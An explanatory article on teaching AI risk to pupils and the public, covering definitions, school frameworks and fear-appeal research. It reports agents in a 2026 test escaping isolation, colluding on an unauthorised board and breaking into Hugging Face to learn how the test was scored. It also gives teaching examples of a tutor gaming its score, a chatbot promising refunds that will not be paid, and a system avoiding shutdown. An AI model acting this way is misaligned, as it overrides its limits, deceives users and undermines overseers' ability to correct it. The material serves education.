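# Teaching non-specialists about AI risk without spreading fear

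## What AI risk education is and who provides it

AI risk education means teaching people what could go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI), why, how likely experts think it is, and what people are doing about it. Most of its audience has no technical training. A session might be a computing lesson for fourteen-year-olds, a parents' evening, or a library talk for a community group.

The field is young and has no agreed syllabus. Some of its topics, such as fake nude pictures of pupils, are already familiar to head teachers. Others are strange and disputed, above all the claim that humans could lose control of AI and go extinct as a result. Some leading researchers and company heads take that claim very seriously, while other informed people consider it a distraction. A teacher may have one lesson to cover all of these topics.

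### What an AI system is

An AI system is a computer program for tasks that would otherwise require human judgement, such as sorting, predicting, writing, drawing or choosing what to do next. Today's systems differ from older software mainly in how they acquire these abilities.

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A programmer might filter junk mail with a rule that discards any message mentioning a lottery prize, then add an exception for people who work at the lottery. With training, developers instead start with a program full of adjustable numbers and a large pile of messages that people have already marked as junk or not junk. The program guesses whether a message is junk, and an automatic procedure compares the guess with the mark and adjusts the numbers so that the guess would be slightly less wrong next time. After enough repetitions, the program can sort messages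 that weren't in the original pile. Nobody wrote the rule it now follows or can read it simply by opening the file.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT are made by the same process on a vastly larger scale. Developers train them on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to give answers that people rate highly. Programs that produce text, pictures or sound are called generative AI. *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives a fair short description of generative AI as using patterns in existing data to predict and produce something new, rather than only copying or sorting what was already there.

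If a program with hand-written rules misbehaves, a programmer can look for the faulty line. With a trained system, developers learn how it behaves largely by testing it, and tests miss things. Much of the expert worry about AI starts from this fact, and a session that taught only this would still be worthwhile.

An AI agent can act towards a goal using tools, such as a web browser or permission to run programs, whereas a chatbot answers a question and then waits. The agent picks a step, carries it out, checks the result and picks another, often with no person approving each step. Typical jobs are booking a trip and repairing software.

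### Words for what can go wrong

*Present harms* are the damage AI already does through deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, video or sound), scams, biased decisions and harmful chatbot conversations. For example, someone took pictures of a 14-year-old girl in Texas and her friend from Instagram, used AI to turn them into fake nudes and shared them among the girl's classmates. Her case accompanies Sequeira's *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble*, a 2026 article for the American news service Stateline.

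*Misuse* is a person's deliberate use of AI to do harm, such as cloning a head teacher's voice to trick the school office. Making the pictures in Texas was also misuse, so a single case can be both misuse and a present harm. The term includes things that have not happened, such as a terrorist using an AI system to help make a deadly virus.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. It can happen without anyone intending harm. Suppose a shop trains a chatbot to get high satisfaction ratings from customers, and the chatbot raises its ratings by promising refunds that the shop does not give. The shop wanted happy customers and honest answers, but it trained the chatbot only for ratings.

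*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The refund chatbot is far from this because the shop can switch it off. An agent that had copied itself onto computers its makers didn't know about would be much closer, because switching off the original would leave the copies running.

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Examples include a virus that kills everyone, and a world where people live in some comfort but AI systems run everything and no vote or strike could ever change that. The second kind of case is easy to forget because the word "extinction" draws most of the attention.

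The scenario that most worries researchers in this area starts with misalignment, which leads to loss of control and then to an existential catastrophe. Each step could fail to follow from the one before, and much of the debate among experts is about how likely that is. Present harms such as deepfakes are already documented. If a speaker groups all of these together as "the dangers of AI", listeners can easily become too certain about extinction or too doubtful about deepfakes, and doubt about deepfakes may leave a child less protected.

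### Literacy, ethics, risk, and what schools mean by "safety"

AI risk education has two close neighbours, AI literacy and AI ethics teaching. *AI literacy* is the knowledge and skills a person needs to understand, use and judge AI systems. This is only a working definition. In *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy*, a report on American schools for the Associated Press news agency, Gecker and Bynum (2026) found that educators don't agree on what AI literacy is or how to teach it, though they increasingly agree that it goes beyond writing good prompts. Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told them that AI literacy "includes knowing when not to use" AI. The European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a framework for AI literacy with lesson plans in June 2026. *AI ethics teaching* deals with right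 and wrong in how AI is made and used, for instance who loses out when a hiring program is biased.

Suppose a chatbot gives a pupil a reference to a scientific study that does not exist. An AI literacy lesson would teach the pupil to look the study up. An ethics lesson might cover who is to blame if the pupil hands in work that cites it. A lesson on AI risk would cover why training leads chatbots to make things up confidently, and what could happen if an AI agent with the same fault acted on its own mistakes. A good teacher may well cover all three topics in one afternoon, but plenty of courses stop after the first or second.

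Researchers use "AI safety" to include preventing misalignment and loss of control, but in schools it usually means something closer to internet safety. The following three examples list neither risk. The education ministry of the United Arab Emirates wrote a guide for parents that names eight risks, which Gulf News' *Is your child using AI?* lists in full. Three concern personal data, and most of the rest concern wrong, biased or unchecked information. The last is "unsafe or inappropriate results", by which the ministry means unsuitable output. Vietnam brought in a national framework for teaching AI in schools from the 2026–27 school year. SGGP's *Teaching children to protect themselves against AI*, an article on how primary schools there approach it, names the dangers as misinformation, leaked data, unsuitable content, dependence on machines and cheating. *AI Literacy Lesson*, by skusmo,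 is from a British website where teachers sell one another materials. It promises to teach the safe use of ChatGPT, and covers fact-checking, fake media and what never to type into a chat.

The lists reasonably focus on what a ten-year-old is most likely to meet. But a parent who sees "AI safety" on a flyer may come with a question about human extinction and sit through an hour on passwords, or the other way round. Organisers can easily avoid this by saying on the flyer which kind of safety they mean.

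### Who does the teaching

School systems are the largest provider of AI risk education. In Utah, the state's AI specialist, Matt Winters, led training for more than 7,000 teachers in a year, almost a third of the state's public-school teachers, according to Gecker and Bynum. The Charleston, South Carolina, school district built a course for teachers and older pupils on how AI tools work, why to check their answers and what not to share with the tools. Its trainer began by showing teachers a world map that an AI tool had just drawn, which was full of absurd errors. The companies that make AI systems also offer schools training, but mostly in how to use their own products, which makes them poorly placed to teach about those products' dangers.

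Outside the school system, charities write lesson materials and send speakers, libraries hold talks and workshops for adults, and science centres put on exhibits. Universities teach courses on AI risk to their own students and sometimes to the public, and some also write materials for schools. Stanford HAI's *Bringing AI Literacy to High Schools* (2023) describes a project in which researchers and ten teachers developed free, short activities for art, history, English and mathematics lessons. The project's director chose short activities because few schools have the timetable space or the money for a whole course on AI. Schools have even less room for a course on AI risk, which is a narrower and more unusual subject.

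Most pupils have been taught little about AI risk. In a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, 85% of teachers had used AI in class in the 2024–25 school year and 86% of students had used it for school or personal reasons, Sequeira reported. Only about half of each group had received any training or information about AI from their school, and few had heard anything about its risks. In a more recent Gallup poll, just 18% of teachers had received formal guidance from their schools on using AI tools, according to the Associated Press' *States and schools around the US are scrambling to develop AI literacy*, a 2026 note to newspaper editors.

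### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Since July 2026, teachers have been able to explain misalignment with a real incident instead of a thought experiment. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could break into computer systems when, between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

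OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, four days after Hugging Face made the break-in public, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). It then moved to contain them. In the terms above, this was misalignment, because the agents' makers had wanted a test result, not a break-in. Whether it was also loss of control is a good question to put to a class. People could still stop the agents once they knew the agents were responsible, but it took them a week after the attack to find out.

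In September 2026, the warnings came from leaders of AI companies. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, arguing that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI (September 2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat (September 2026) in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

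Ten days after Amodei's essay, the newspaper Education Week asked how American schools should respond to such news. Klein (2026), in *Headlines Warn of an AI Apocalypse. How Should Schools Respond?*, found no agreement. Justin Reich, who studies teaching at MIT, told her that educators have plenty of present harms to discuss without speculating about future ones. Heidi Sipe, a school superintendent in Oregon, expected age-appropriate discussions to keep including the possible dangers. Jeremy Roschelle of the education non-profit Digital Promise predicted that the stories would increase support for bans, because frightened people want to pause.

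The biggest bans had come first. New York City announced on 2 September that it would keep generative AI away from pupils up to eighth grade (age 13 or 14) for a year. *New York City is putting the brakes on AI*, from ConsumerAffairs, reports that the wider policy affects nearly 600,000 students. News emerged the same day that administrators in Los Angeles had barred all students from using generative AI on school devices. Officials in both cities talked mainly about screen time and learning, but the head of New York's teachers' union, whom Taitt quotes in *No AI until high school*, said parents were upset because "all they hear are these horror stories".

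Both cities continued to teach about AI. New York promised its high-school students two 45-minute lessons a year on what AI is and is not, bias, risks, ethics and careers, which leaves perhaps 15 minutes for risk. Students in Los Angeles are allowed to learn about AI but not to use it, so their teachers need *unplugged activities*, lessons that teach a computing idea with cards, games or role play and no computer.

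Teachers who looked to their state government for help found little that was definite. Gecker and Bynum counted 37 states with official AI guidance for schools, but the list in the Associated Press note to editors reaches 37 only by including Puerto Rico, a territory, and it leaves out New York and Florida. The guidance is not binding and seldom defines AI literacy. A few states have gone further by passing laws. Alabama now requires students to pass a computer science course that includes AI before they leave high school, according to FutureEd (2026), an education think tank.

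Disputes over AI in schools continued through the autumn. In November the school board of Sarasota, Florida, voted three to one to adopt a seven-page AI policy, over the objections of high-school students who called it vague and contradictory. WUSF's *Sarasota students warn of harms of AI in schools* (2026) reports that the superintendent conceded the language required by the state might be inadequate. Later that month the Los Angeles school district used another company's filter to block the AI summaries in Google's search results, after Google had said that schools could not have the search without them. The Los Angeles Times's *LAUSD blocks Google AI* (2026) notes that the block might be temporary. *Teachers Debate AI in Classrooms* (2026) prints a selection of answers from Education Week's survey of educators between August and October, which found them divided on whether AI belongs in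 education at all.

Nearly all of this argument is about whether children should use AI. Much less attention has gone to what to tell them about its dangers, and the adults who do raise the subject want both to warn children and to put them at ease. *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI* (Bernard and McNall, 2026), a September newspaper column, opened with Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, but its stated purpose was to get schools and parents talking with children so that they feel at ease with the technology. It is far from obvious that one conversation can do both. It is also unclear whether people can come to understand a serious and disputed risk without becoming frightened and avoiding the subject, or accepting reassurance that nobody is in a position to give.

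## What it means to understand AI risk

A person understands an AI risk when they can explain step by step how the harm could happen, do the same for a case that nobody has walked them through, and say which steps informed people doubt and why.

The unfamiliar case matters because pupils can memorise an example without understanding it. After a class has discussed the shop chatbot that raised its ratings by promising refunds, the teacher could ask about a hospital that trains an AI system to shorten its waiting list. A pupil who suggests that the system might take people off the list without treating them, rather than repeating the answer about refunds, has understood that a system can meet its target without doing what people wanted.

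Someone who can repeat the steps from misalignment to extinction but has no idea which ones might be wrong has probably learned them as a story.

Understanding of this kind comes in degrees. A nine-year-old who can explain why the number of finished worksheets is a poor way to judge a tutor has understood one part of the problem, which is enough at that age. At the more advanced end, *Beyond Prompting* (Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week course for graduate students in Japan. It defines AI safety education as learning to recognise common ways that AI fails, plan simple tests for them and propose practical fixes. A parents' evening won't get that far, but "how would you check?" is a good question for parents too.

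### Four things people mistake for understanding

A person can hear about an AI risk without understanding it. A parent may know from the news that AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If she thinks a criminal told them to do it, she has mistaken a case of misalignment for misuse, and will expect the police to deal with it.

People can worry about a risk whether or not they understand how it works. Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues, in *Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed members of the public before and after a free online course in Cyprus in 2025. The 169 people who finished it scored higher on an AI literacy scale afterwards. Their negative attitudes to AI barely moved, from 2.73 to 2.76 on a five-point scale, which could easily be chance, and their positive attitudes rose slightly, from 3.79 to 3.87. So it seems people can learn about AI without becoming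 much more negative about it. But about half of those who registered didn't finish, and the course covered everyday technologies such as search engines and facial recognition. A session on extinction might well affect people's feelings more.

If you end a talk by asking who is now convinced, you measure agreement with the speaker. People may agree because the speaker seemed clever or because everyone else was nodding. Pupils may also agree because the person asking marks their work.

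Confidence is harder to separate from understanding, because course evaluations often measure confidence and report it as understanding. People in the Cyprus study rated statements from 1 to 5 on the literacy scale, so a higher score could mean that they knew more or just that they felt more confident. The final survey for the course in Japan has the same problem. Of the 35 students, 19 answered it, and 16 of those felt they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of reasoning about ethics and safety. The students' project reports would be better evidence, since the teachers graded them partly on how clearly they analysed a risk.

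### Two pupils

A pupil who is asked what she thinks about AI says "AI might kill us all". When asked how, she says she saw it in a video. She has heard of the risk, agrees with the people who warn about it and may be frightened, but she doesn't understand it. Her judgement may still be reasonable, since most of us accept what doctors tell us about vaccines without being able to explain an immune response, and some of the people who warn about extinction are leading researchers. But she can't tell whether a given piece of news makes the danger more or less likely, and the next confident speaker she watches could talk her out of her belief.

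Another pupil thinks the risk is small. He can still explain that developers train AI systems on things they can measure, so a very capable system might end up pursuing something nobody wanted. He adds that it might work around attempts to switch it off, since it can't reach its goal while it is off. But he thinks companies would notice this behaviour in weaker systems long before it became dangerous. He may be wrong about that, but he understands the risk far better than she does, and a teacher who marked him down for his conclusion would be grading whether he agrees rather than whether he understands.

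His reason matters, though. If he had said that the risk is small because computers aren't alive, it would have shown that he could recite the argument but didn't follow it, since no step requires a living computer. The definition also excludes believers who can recite every step to extinction but can't name one that a sceptic would question.

### Five ideas within reach of a non-specialist

Five ideas are enough to move someone from the first pupil's position to the second's, or to a well-informed version of the first position. The questions below are all about one imaginary AI tutor, so a session leader can ask them one after another.

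| Idea | In two sentences | A question to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line. | Developers give a program a huge number of examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts it until its answers improve. Nobody writes the rules it ends up following. | The tutor says something cruel to a pupil. Why can't the company just find the line of code responsible and delete it? |
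| Training rewards a measurable stand-in for what we want. | Training needs a score, and much of what we care about is hard to score. Developers reward something they can count, and a system can raise the count without delivering what they hoped for. | The company trained the tutor to get pupils through as many exercises as possible. How could it score well and still teach badly? |
| Skill at reaching goals does not bring good goals. | A system can get better at reaching a goal while the goal stays as bad as it was. The extra skill can then make the result worse. | Would a much cleverer version of the same tutor solve the problem? |
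| A more capable and more independent system is harder to check. | Anyone can read a short answer and look for mistakes. Few people could check hundreds of actions, or work that is beyond their own ability. | The tutor can now plan its own lessons, write to parents and change timetables. How would the school know whether it was doing a good job? |
| Experts disagree about how bad this could get. | Informed people can agree that AI systems go wrong in these ways and still disagree about how powerful the systems will become and whether people will keep them in check. Some of them fear extinction, and others think it very unlikely. | Two experts agree about everything that could go wrong with the tutor, but only one fears that AI will cause human extinction. What might they disagree about? |

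The other four ideas all depend on the one about training. Someone who believes that programmers write every rule an AI system follows will assume, when one misbehaves, that a programmer wrote a bad rule. The right answer to the question about the cruel tutor is that no line of code makes the tutor cruel, so the company has to train it further or filter its answers, and then test it again.

*Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), the OECD and European Union's AI literacy framework for schools, includes a good exercise on this. Pupils direct a classmate playing a robot to sort pictures of rubbish by fixed rules. They then see what the "robot" does with pictures the rules don't fit, and look at how a system could instead use patterns in collected data.

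The algorithms that pick the next video in a feed are generally AI, trained on records of what people watched. The usual misconception is that "algorithms" aren't AI, as when someone says that a video feed is just an algorithm. Plenty of algorithms aren't AI, since an algorithm is any step-by-step procedure, including long division. A pupil who thinks that AI means chatbots will overlook video feeds, and may also overlook the program that sorts job applications.

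Once people see that developers steer a system by scoring it, they can ask what the score measures. The tutor could get through more exercises by setting very easy ones, or by giving away the answers. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. A tutor that sets easy exercises is doing what its training rewarded, but people tend to assume that it has broken. DebateUS's *Teaching AI* (2026), a thirteen-module course outline for high-school teachers, corrects this assumption with the sentence "Nothing malfunctioned" in its summary of how agents go wrong.

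Pupils often reply, rightly, that the company should choose a better score. But if it rewards test marks instead, the tutor may drill pupils on past questions and skip everything else. Each improvement closes some loopholes, but it is hard to know whether any remain. Teenagers will recognise the problem from apps, where a company can measure how long people spend more easily than whether that time did them any good. In one of the framework's activities for more advanced learners, they look at how features such as "streak" counts and overly agreeable chatbot replies might increase engagement.

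Without the idea of a stand-in, an AI system with bad goals sounds like an evil one, and people fall for the stubborn misconception that AI must be conscious or malicious to be dangerous. The tutor has no ill will, and making it cleverer would only help it find more ways to get exercises finished. The danger also doesn't depend on whether AI "really" thinks. The framework's German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), describes AI systems as producing outputs that are likely to reach an objective or earn a reward, without consciousness, understanding or intention. DebateUS deliberately leaves the question of understanding open in its first module. A teacher can take either view, because the argument about risk requires only that AI systems produce outputs likely to reach an objective.

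The framework has pupils pick out and replace misleading phrases such as "AI thinks" and "AI understands". This is useful for a child who regards a chatbot as a friend, but a pupil could wrongly conclude from it that AI systems have no goals of any kind and so can't work against what people want. Teachers can help by explaining that "goal" here means only the result that a system's behaviour tends towards, much as a chess program's moves tend towards checkmate.

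Knowing what someone wants is different from pursuing it. A con artist, for example, usually knows exactly what his victims want. This distinction helps when a pupil objects that a clever tutor would know that parents want their children to learn. The tutor probably would know, since today's chatbots are already good at working out what people mean, but it might not pursue what the parents want.

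The same idea explains why the second pupil talked about the off switch. Most goals are easier to reach with more money, more computers and no interruptions. A system that plans well might therefore avoid being switched off even though nobody trained it to value its own survival. The first pupil was missing this step, and without it extinction sounds far-fetched.

Skill doesn't bring good goals, so someone has to check even the most capable systems, and checking gets harder as they take on longer jobs. DebateUS illustrates this with arithmetic. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, its mistakes are unrelated, and nothing corrects them. Its chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. For 200 steps, the chance is roughly one in 28,500. Real agents do better because they often catch their own errors, but whoever checks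 the work must still find the remaining ones among 200 steps. Shortcuts that a system takes because its score rewards them can be harder to find than ordinary mistakes, since the result may look fine.

The misconception to correct here is that AI needs a body, such as a killer robot's, to do harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were only software. Still, a teacher shouldn't laugh at the idea of killer robots, because armed drones exist and are a serious subject. Students may also think about killer robots less than adults suppose. In a 2021 survey by Ghotbi and Ho of the moral concerns students in Japan had about AI, reproduced by Phan and colleagues, 58% of answers were about unemployment and only 3% were about malicious AI. But the survey predates ChatGPT, and one country's students may not be typical.

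Experts disagree largely about the other four ideas, so their disagreement makes little sense to someone who hasn't learned them. They disagree about whether developers will find ways to train systems on what we actually want, and whether methods of checking will keep up with what the systems can do. Someone who knows that these are the questions can follow an argument between two experts, rather than hearing only that one is gloomy and the other cheerful.

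Definitions cause a lot of confusion in discussions of artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly a system that can handle new tasks in any field, so it is worth asking for one early. But DebateUS goes too far in claiming that almost every disagreement about artificial general intelligence is about terms. Two people can agree on a definition, and even on when such a system will arrive, and still disagree about whether anyone could correct it once it existed.

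Experts can agree about how training works and about what happened in July while giving very different odds of extinction. People also tend to conclude from such disagreement that nobody knows anything, or that the truth must lie halfway between the two sides, but neither conclusion follows. Disagreement this wide among informed people about something so serious is a good reason not to be sure of either extreme.

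Each of the five ideas depends on the one before it, but a lesson doesn't have to teach them in that order. DebateUS warns teachers against casually rearranging its modules, which build similarly from training to agents to control, but this is a course designer's judgement, not a research finding. A teacher with only one lesson could just as well start with the July break-in and work backwards, asking why the agents did it until the class gets to training.

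### What the official frameworks include

A school that wants to teach any of this will probably look first for an official framework. More than 2,000 people commented on a draft of the OECD and European Commission's framework before it was finished, according to Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*. Some older lesson materials still follow the draft, which teachers can recognise by its 22 competences and a part called "design AI" (European Commission, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, 2025). The final version has 19 competences and calls that part "Shape AI".

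The framework isn't binding, but it contributes to the 2029 round of PISA, the OECD's international tests of fifteen-year-olds, which will cover media and AI literacy for the first time. Education ministries care about PISA results, so schools may well not teach what the framework leaves out.

The OECD and European Union's framework defines AI literacy as including the ability to critically judge AI's benefits, risks and ethical implications. It also lists 17 statements of what pupils should know, which cover biased data, false information, manipulation, data collected without consent, and energy and water use. One is that people should understand, review and regulate AI systems to get the most benefit and the least harm. The framework also warns at length about chatbot companions, which 72% of American teenagers in one survey had used. Rowe adds that refusing to use AI can be a responsible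 choice.

The framework covers the five ideas unevenly. It handles training well, both in the rubbish-sorting exercise and in a statement that some systems learn by trial and error, guided by rewards, but it doesn't cover what happens when the reward is a poor stand-in for the intended goal. On checking, pupils discuss when a person should override a self-driving car and learn that it is sometimes difficult or impossible to explain how an algorithm reaches its results. One of the references for that last point is the International AI Safety Report, which also discusses loss of control, a topic missing from the framework's statements and competences. The competence closest to misalignment is about noticing when the use of AI has effects that differ from the user's immediate goals, illustrated by an advertising tool that follows people's browsing. None of the statements or competences mentions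 extinction, or that experts disagree about how dangerous AI could become.

UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, published its *AI competency framework for students* in 2024, and the OECD and the European Union drew on it. The framework lists 12 competencies in four groups: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. The competency titles most closely related to risk are "human agency" and "safe and responsible use", and no title refers to loss of control.

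These gaps are understandable, since both frameworks have to work in many countries and the European one starts in primary school. Still, one competence is devoted to energy use and none to loss of control, and a pupil could master the whole framework without being able to say why anyone worries about extinction. That pupil will have learned little at school that helps them judge an alarming headline.

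A teacher who has to follow the framework can use its own activities to cover part of what it leaves out. In one of the simplest, pupils decide what would make a music recommender successful. The teacher only has to ask what might happen if the company trained the recommender on those criteria alone. The teacher will need material from elsewhere to explain that an AI can be skilled without having good goals, and to cover the disagreement among experts.

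## Fear, worry and anxiety, and what they do to learning and action

Session leaders may play down the danger to avoid frightening people, or play it up to get them to act. Psychologists have studied the second approach for more than seventy years, mostly with subjects such as smoking, vaccination and dangerous driving. A few researchers have now tested it with AI risk.

### Four ways of being afraid

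*Fear* is an emotional response to a real or imagined threat. It is often useful, and the right amount keeps people out of life-threatening danger, according to *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19*. *Worry* is the thinking about what might go wrong that accompanies fear. *Anxiety* combines tension, worried thoughts and bodily changes such as raised blood pressure, and it can continue without a definite threat. It may be a passing state, a lasting tendency or a clinical disorder, according to Dorison's *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety with little-to-no concomitant benefits* (2022). *Alarm* is a sudden feeling that somebody must act at once, and it spreads easily between people.

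Suppose a girl opens her phone and finds a fake nude picture of herself. At that moment she feels fear. If she lies awake that night wondering who has seen it, that is worry. If her stomach still tightens three weeks later whenever the phone buzzes, that is anxiety. And if the head teacher emails every parent at midnight to announce a ban on phones, he is acting out of alarm.

Researchers don't always distinguish between fear, worry and anxiety. Dorison's measure of anxiety, for instance, averaged how anxious, afraid and fearful people said they felt.

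A concern is proportionate if its strength roughly matches how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Informed people give very different odds of extinction, so a teacher can't tell a pupil how much fear is proportionate.

It is easier to tell whether a concern is disrupting someone's life than whether it is justified. Signs of disruption include trouble sleeping, doing schoolwork, seeing friends or thinking about other things. One bad night after a disturbing lesson is nothing unusual. But if a boy has stopped revising a month later because he doesn't expect to live to thirty, he needs help from an adult, whichever experts turn out to be right. A safety researcher who has a well-informed view of the danger but can't sleep because of it needs support. Someone who is certain that killer robots will arrive next year but still enjoys his weekends needs better information.

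### Witte's model of how people react to a threat

The same warning can lead one person to act and another to change the subject. The best-known explanation is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992.

Witte's model grew out of older work. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises three defensive reactions to anxiety-provoking topics that Janis and Feshbach described in 1953. People may stop paying attention, become hostile to the speaker and reject the arguments, or avoid the subject by forgetting what they heard, losing interest or deciding that the threat is unimportant. Leventhal's parallel process model of 1970 then separated efforts to control the danger from efforts to control the fear. Witte's version set out when people would do each.

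A man at a library talk might hear that criminals use AI to clone a relative's voice and then phone to ask for money. He would first judge how bad this would be (its severity) and whether it could happen to him (his susceptibility). If he thinks that he has no money worth stealing, or that nobody would bother with his family, he loses interest and considers the threat no further.

If the threat seems serious and likely to affect him, he becomes afraid and then judges whether anything can be done. Psychologists call this judgement *efficacy*. It includes the belief that an action works (response efficacy) and the belief that one can take it, either alone (self-efficacy) or with others (collective efficacy). The speaker has suggested that families agree on a secret word to use on the phone. The man wonders whether that would stop a scammer and whether he could get his mother to remember the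 word.

If he thinks the precaution would work and that he could manage it, he deals with the danger by ringing his mother that evening. Witte's model calls this danger control. If he thinks it's hopeless, he deals with his fear instead, which the model calls fear control. He may tell himself that he would know his own daughter's voice anywhere, or that the speaker was exaggerating to sell a book. This makes him feel better but leaves him as easy to rob as before. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who respond to a warning by persuading themselves that they can text safely.

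A fourteen-year-old at a talk on extinction hears about a threat that is as severe as a threat can be and includes her, but she can't think of anything she could do that would work. On Witte's model, she is likely to stop paying attention, make jokes or decide that it's all science fiction. This is the main theoretical reason to expect talk of extinction to backfire.

A teacher should be careful about using the model to interpret pupils' behaviour, because someone who treats all doubt as a defence against fear can't find out whether the doubters are right. The boy making jokes may just be bored. A pupil who doubts the danger because he thinks companies would notice dangerous behaviour in weaker systems has given a reason, and the teacher should answer it.

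The model is also about whether people follow advice, and a lesson on AI risk may not give any. The model still matters for learning, because a pupil who stops listening or forgets what she heard hasn't learned much.

### What experiments on fear appeals have found

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to change belief or behaviour by describing a threat. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the fullest attempt to combine the results of fear-appeal experiments into one estimate, a method called meta-analysis. It covers 248 groups of participants, 27,372 people in all, and compares those who saw a frightening message with those who saw a milder one or none.

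The frightening messages had a real but small effect, with an average *d* of 0.29. This statistic is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by how widely individuals' scores usually vary. With a *d* of 0.29, if you picked one person at random from each group, the person who saw the frightening version would agree more with its advice about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

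| What the researchers compared | *d* | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| A frightening message with a milder one or none | 0.29 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| The same, if the message included a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| The same, if it included no such statement | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| The same, if it recommended doing something once | 0.43 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
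| The same, if it recommended doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| A very frightening message with a moderately frightening one | −0.05 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |

The last row compares very frightening messages with moderate ones, and the extra fear seemed to make no difference. On this evidence, neither side of an old argument was right. Janis and others had expected very frightening messages to do worse because people would defend themselves, while their opponents had expected more fear to work better. But only 21 groups had tested this properly, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.34 to 0.24.

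Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that fear appeals work in nearly all circumstances and that nobody had identified any in which they backfire. Critics dispute this. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had already argued that most of the research couldn't settle whether fear appeals work. They found only six experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and then measured what people did. In those experiments, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31). Raising efficacy had a larger effect (*d* = 0.71), but only when the threat was high. They advised against using threats unless a trial run had shown that the programme raises efficacy.

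Kok, Peters and colleagues concluded in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018) that the evidence doesn't support positive effects of fear appeals, except in rare circumstances. White and Albarracín replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood* (2018) that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Albarracín also co-wrote the 2015 meta-analysis, so this is partly an argument between two teams over how to read the same studies.

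A message that leaves out efficacy doesn't make its audience feel helpless, so the two positions are closer than they sound. People who watch a frightening film about car crashes already know how to fasten a seat belt. Some of the messages that worked without mentioning efficacy may have done so because the audience already felt able to act. Few people come to a talk on AI risk with any idea of what they could do about misalignment, so the critics' figures are the safer guide, even though they come from only six studies.

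The meta-analysis has two further gaps that matter to teachers. It measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so it can't show whether frightened people learned more or less. And more than half of its groups were university students. Only 17 groups were high-school students, with an average effect of 0.35, and 13 were children, with an effect of 0.25 that could be chance. In one small experiment included in the meta-analysis, Sturges and Rogers (1996) gave threatening messages to children, teenagers and adults, with or without encouragement that they could cope. The threat had an effect of 0.43 on children and 0.32 on teenagers when it came with encouragement, but almost none without it (0.02 and 0.05). Each of these comparisons included only 22 to 37 people, so the numbers are rough, but they go in the direction Witte would expect.

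In another old experiment in the pool, Smart and Fejer (1974) tested threatening messages about drugs. Messages about marijuana barely changed the intentions of either users or non-users, but a message about a drug the researchers had made up had a very large effect (1.66). This is plausibly because people could judge the marijuana messages by what they already knew, but knew nothing about the invented drug. Most audiences have just as little knowledge by which to judge a confident claim about extinction, so a frightening talk might influence them strongly whether or not it was accurate.

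Fear appeals also tend to have weaker effects on what people do than on what they think. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people then got vaccinated. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal and found no difference.

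Fear can strengthen a false belief. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which parents saw pictures of sick children that were meant to show why vaccines matter. The pictures increased belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism. This is only one result, but it is a good reason to check what people believe after a frightening session, as well as how strongly they feel.

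### Frightening articles about AI

The most direct evidence on AI risk comes from an experiment with 1,200 Americans that Johanna Roniger ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read nothing, and the other three each read a different article explaining that AI was advancing fast and could lead to catastrophe through misuse or misalignment. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising work on reducing them, and the mixed article began with fear and moved on to hope.

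The fear article raised people's estimates of the risk from AI the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the fear article gave the risk the highest rating, compared with 2% of those who read no article. The fear article's readers were also a third as likely as that group to call the risk extremely low.

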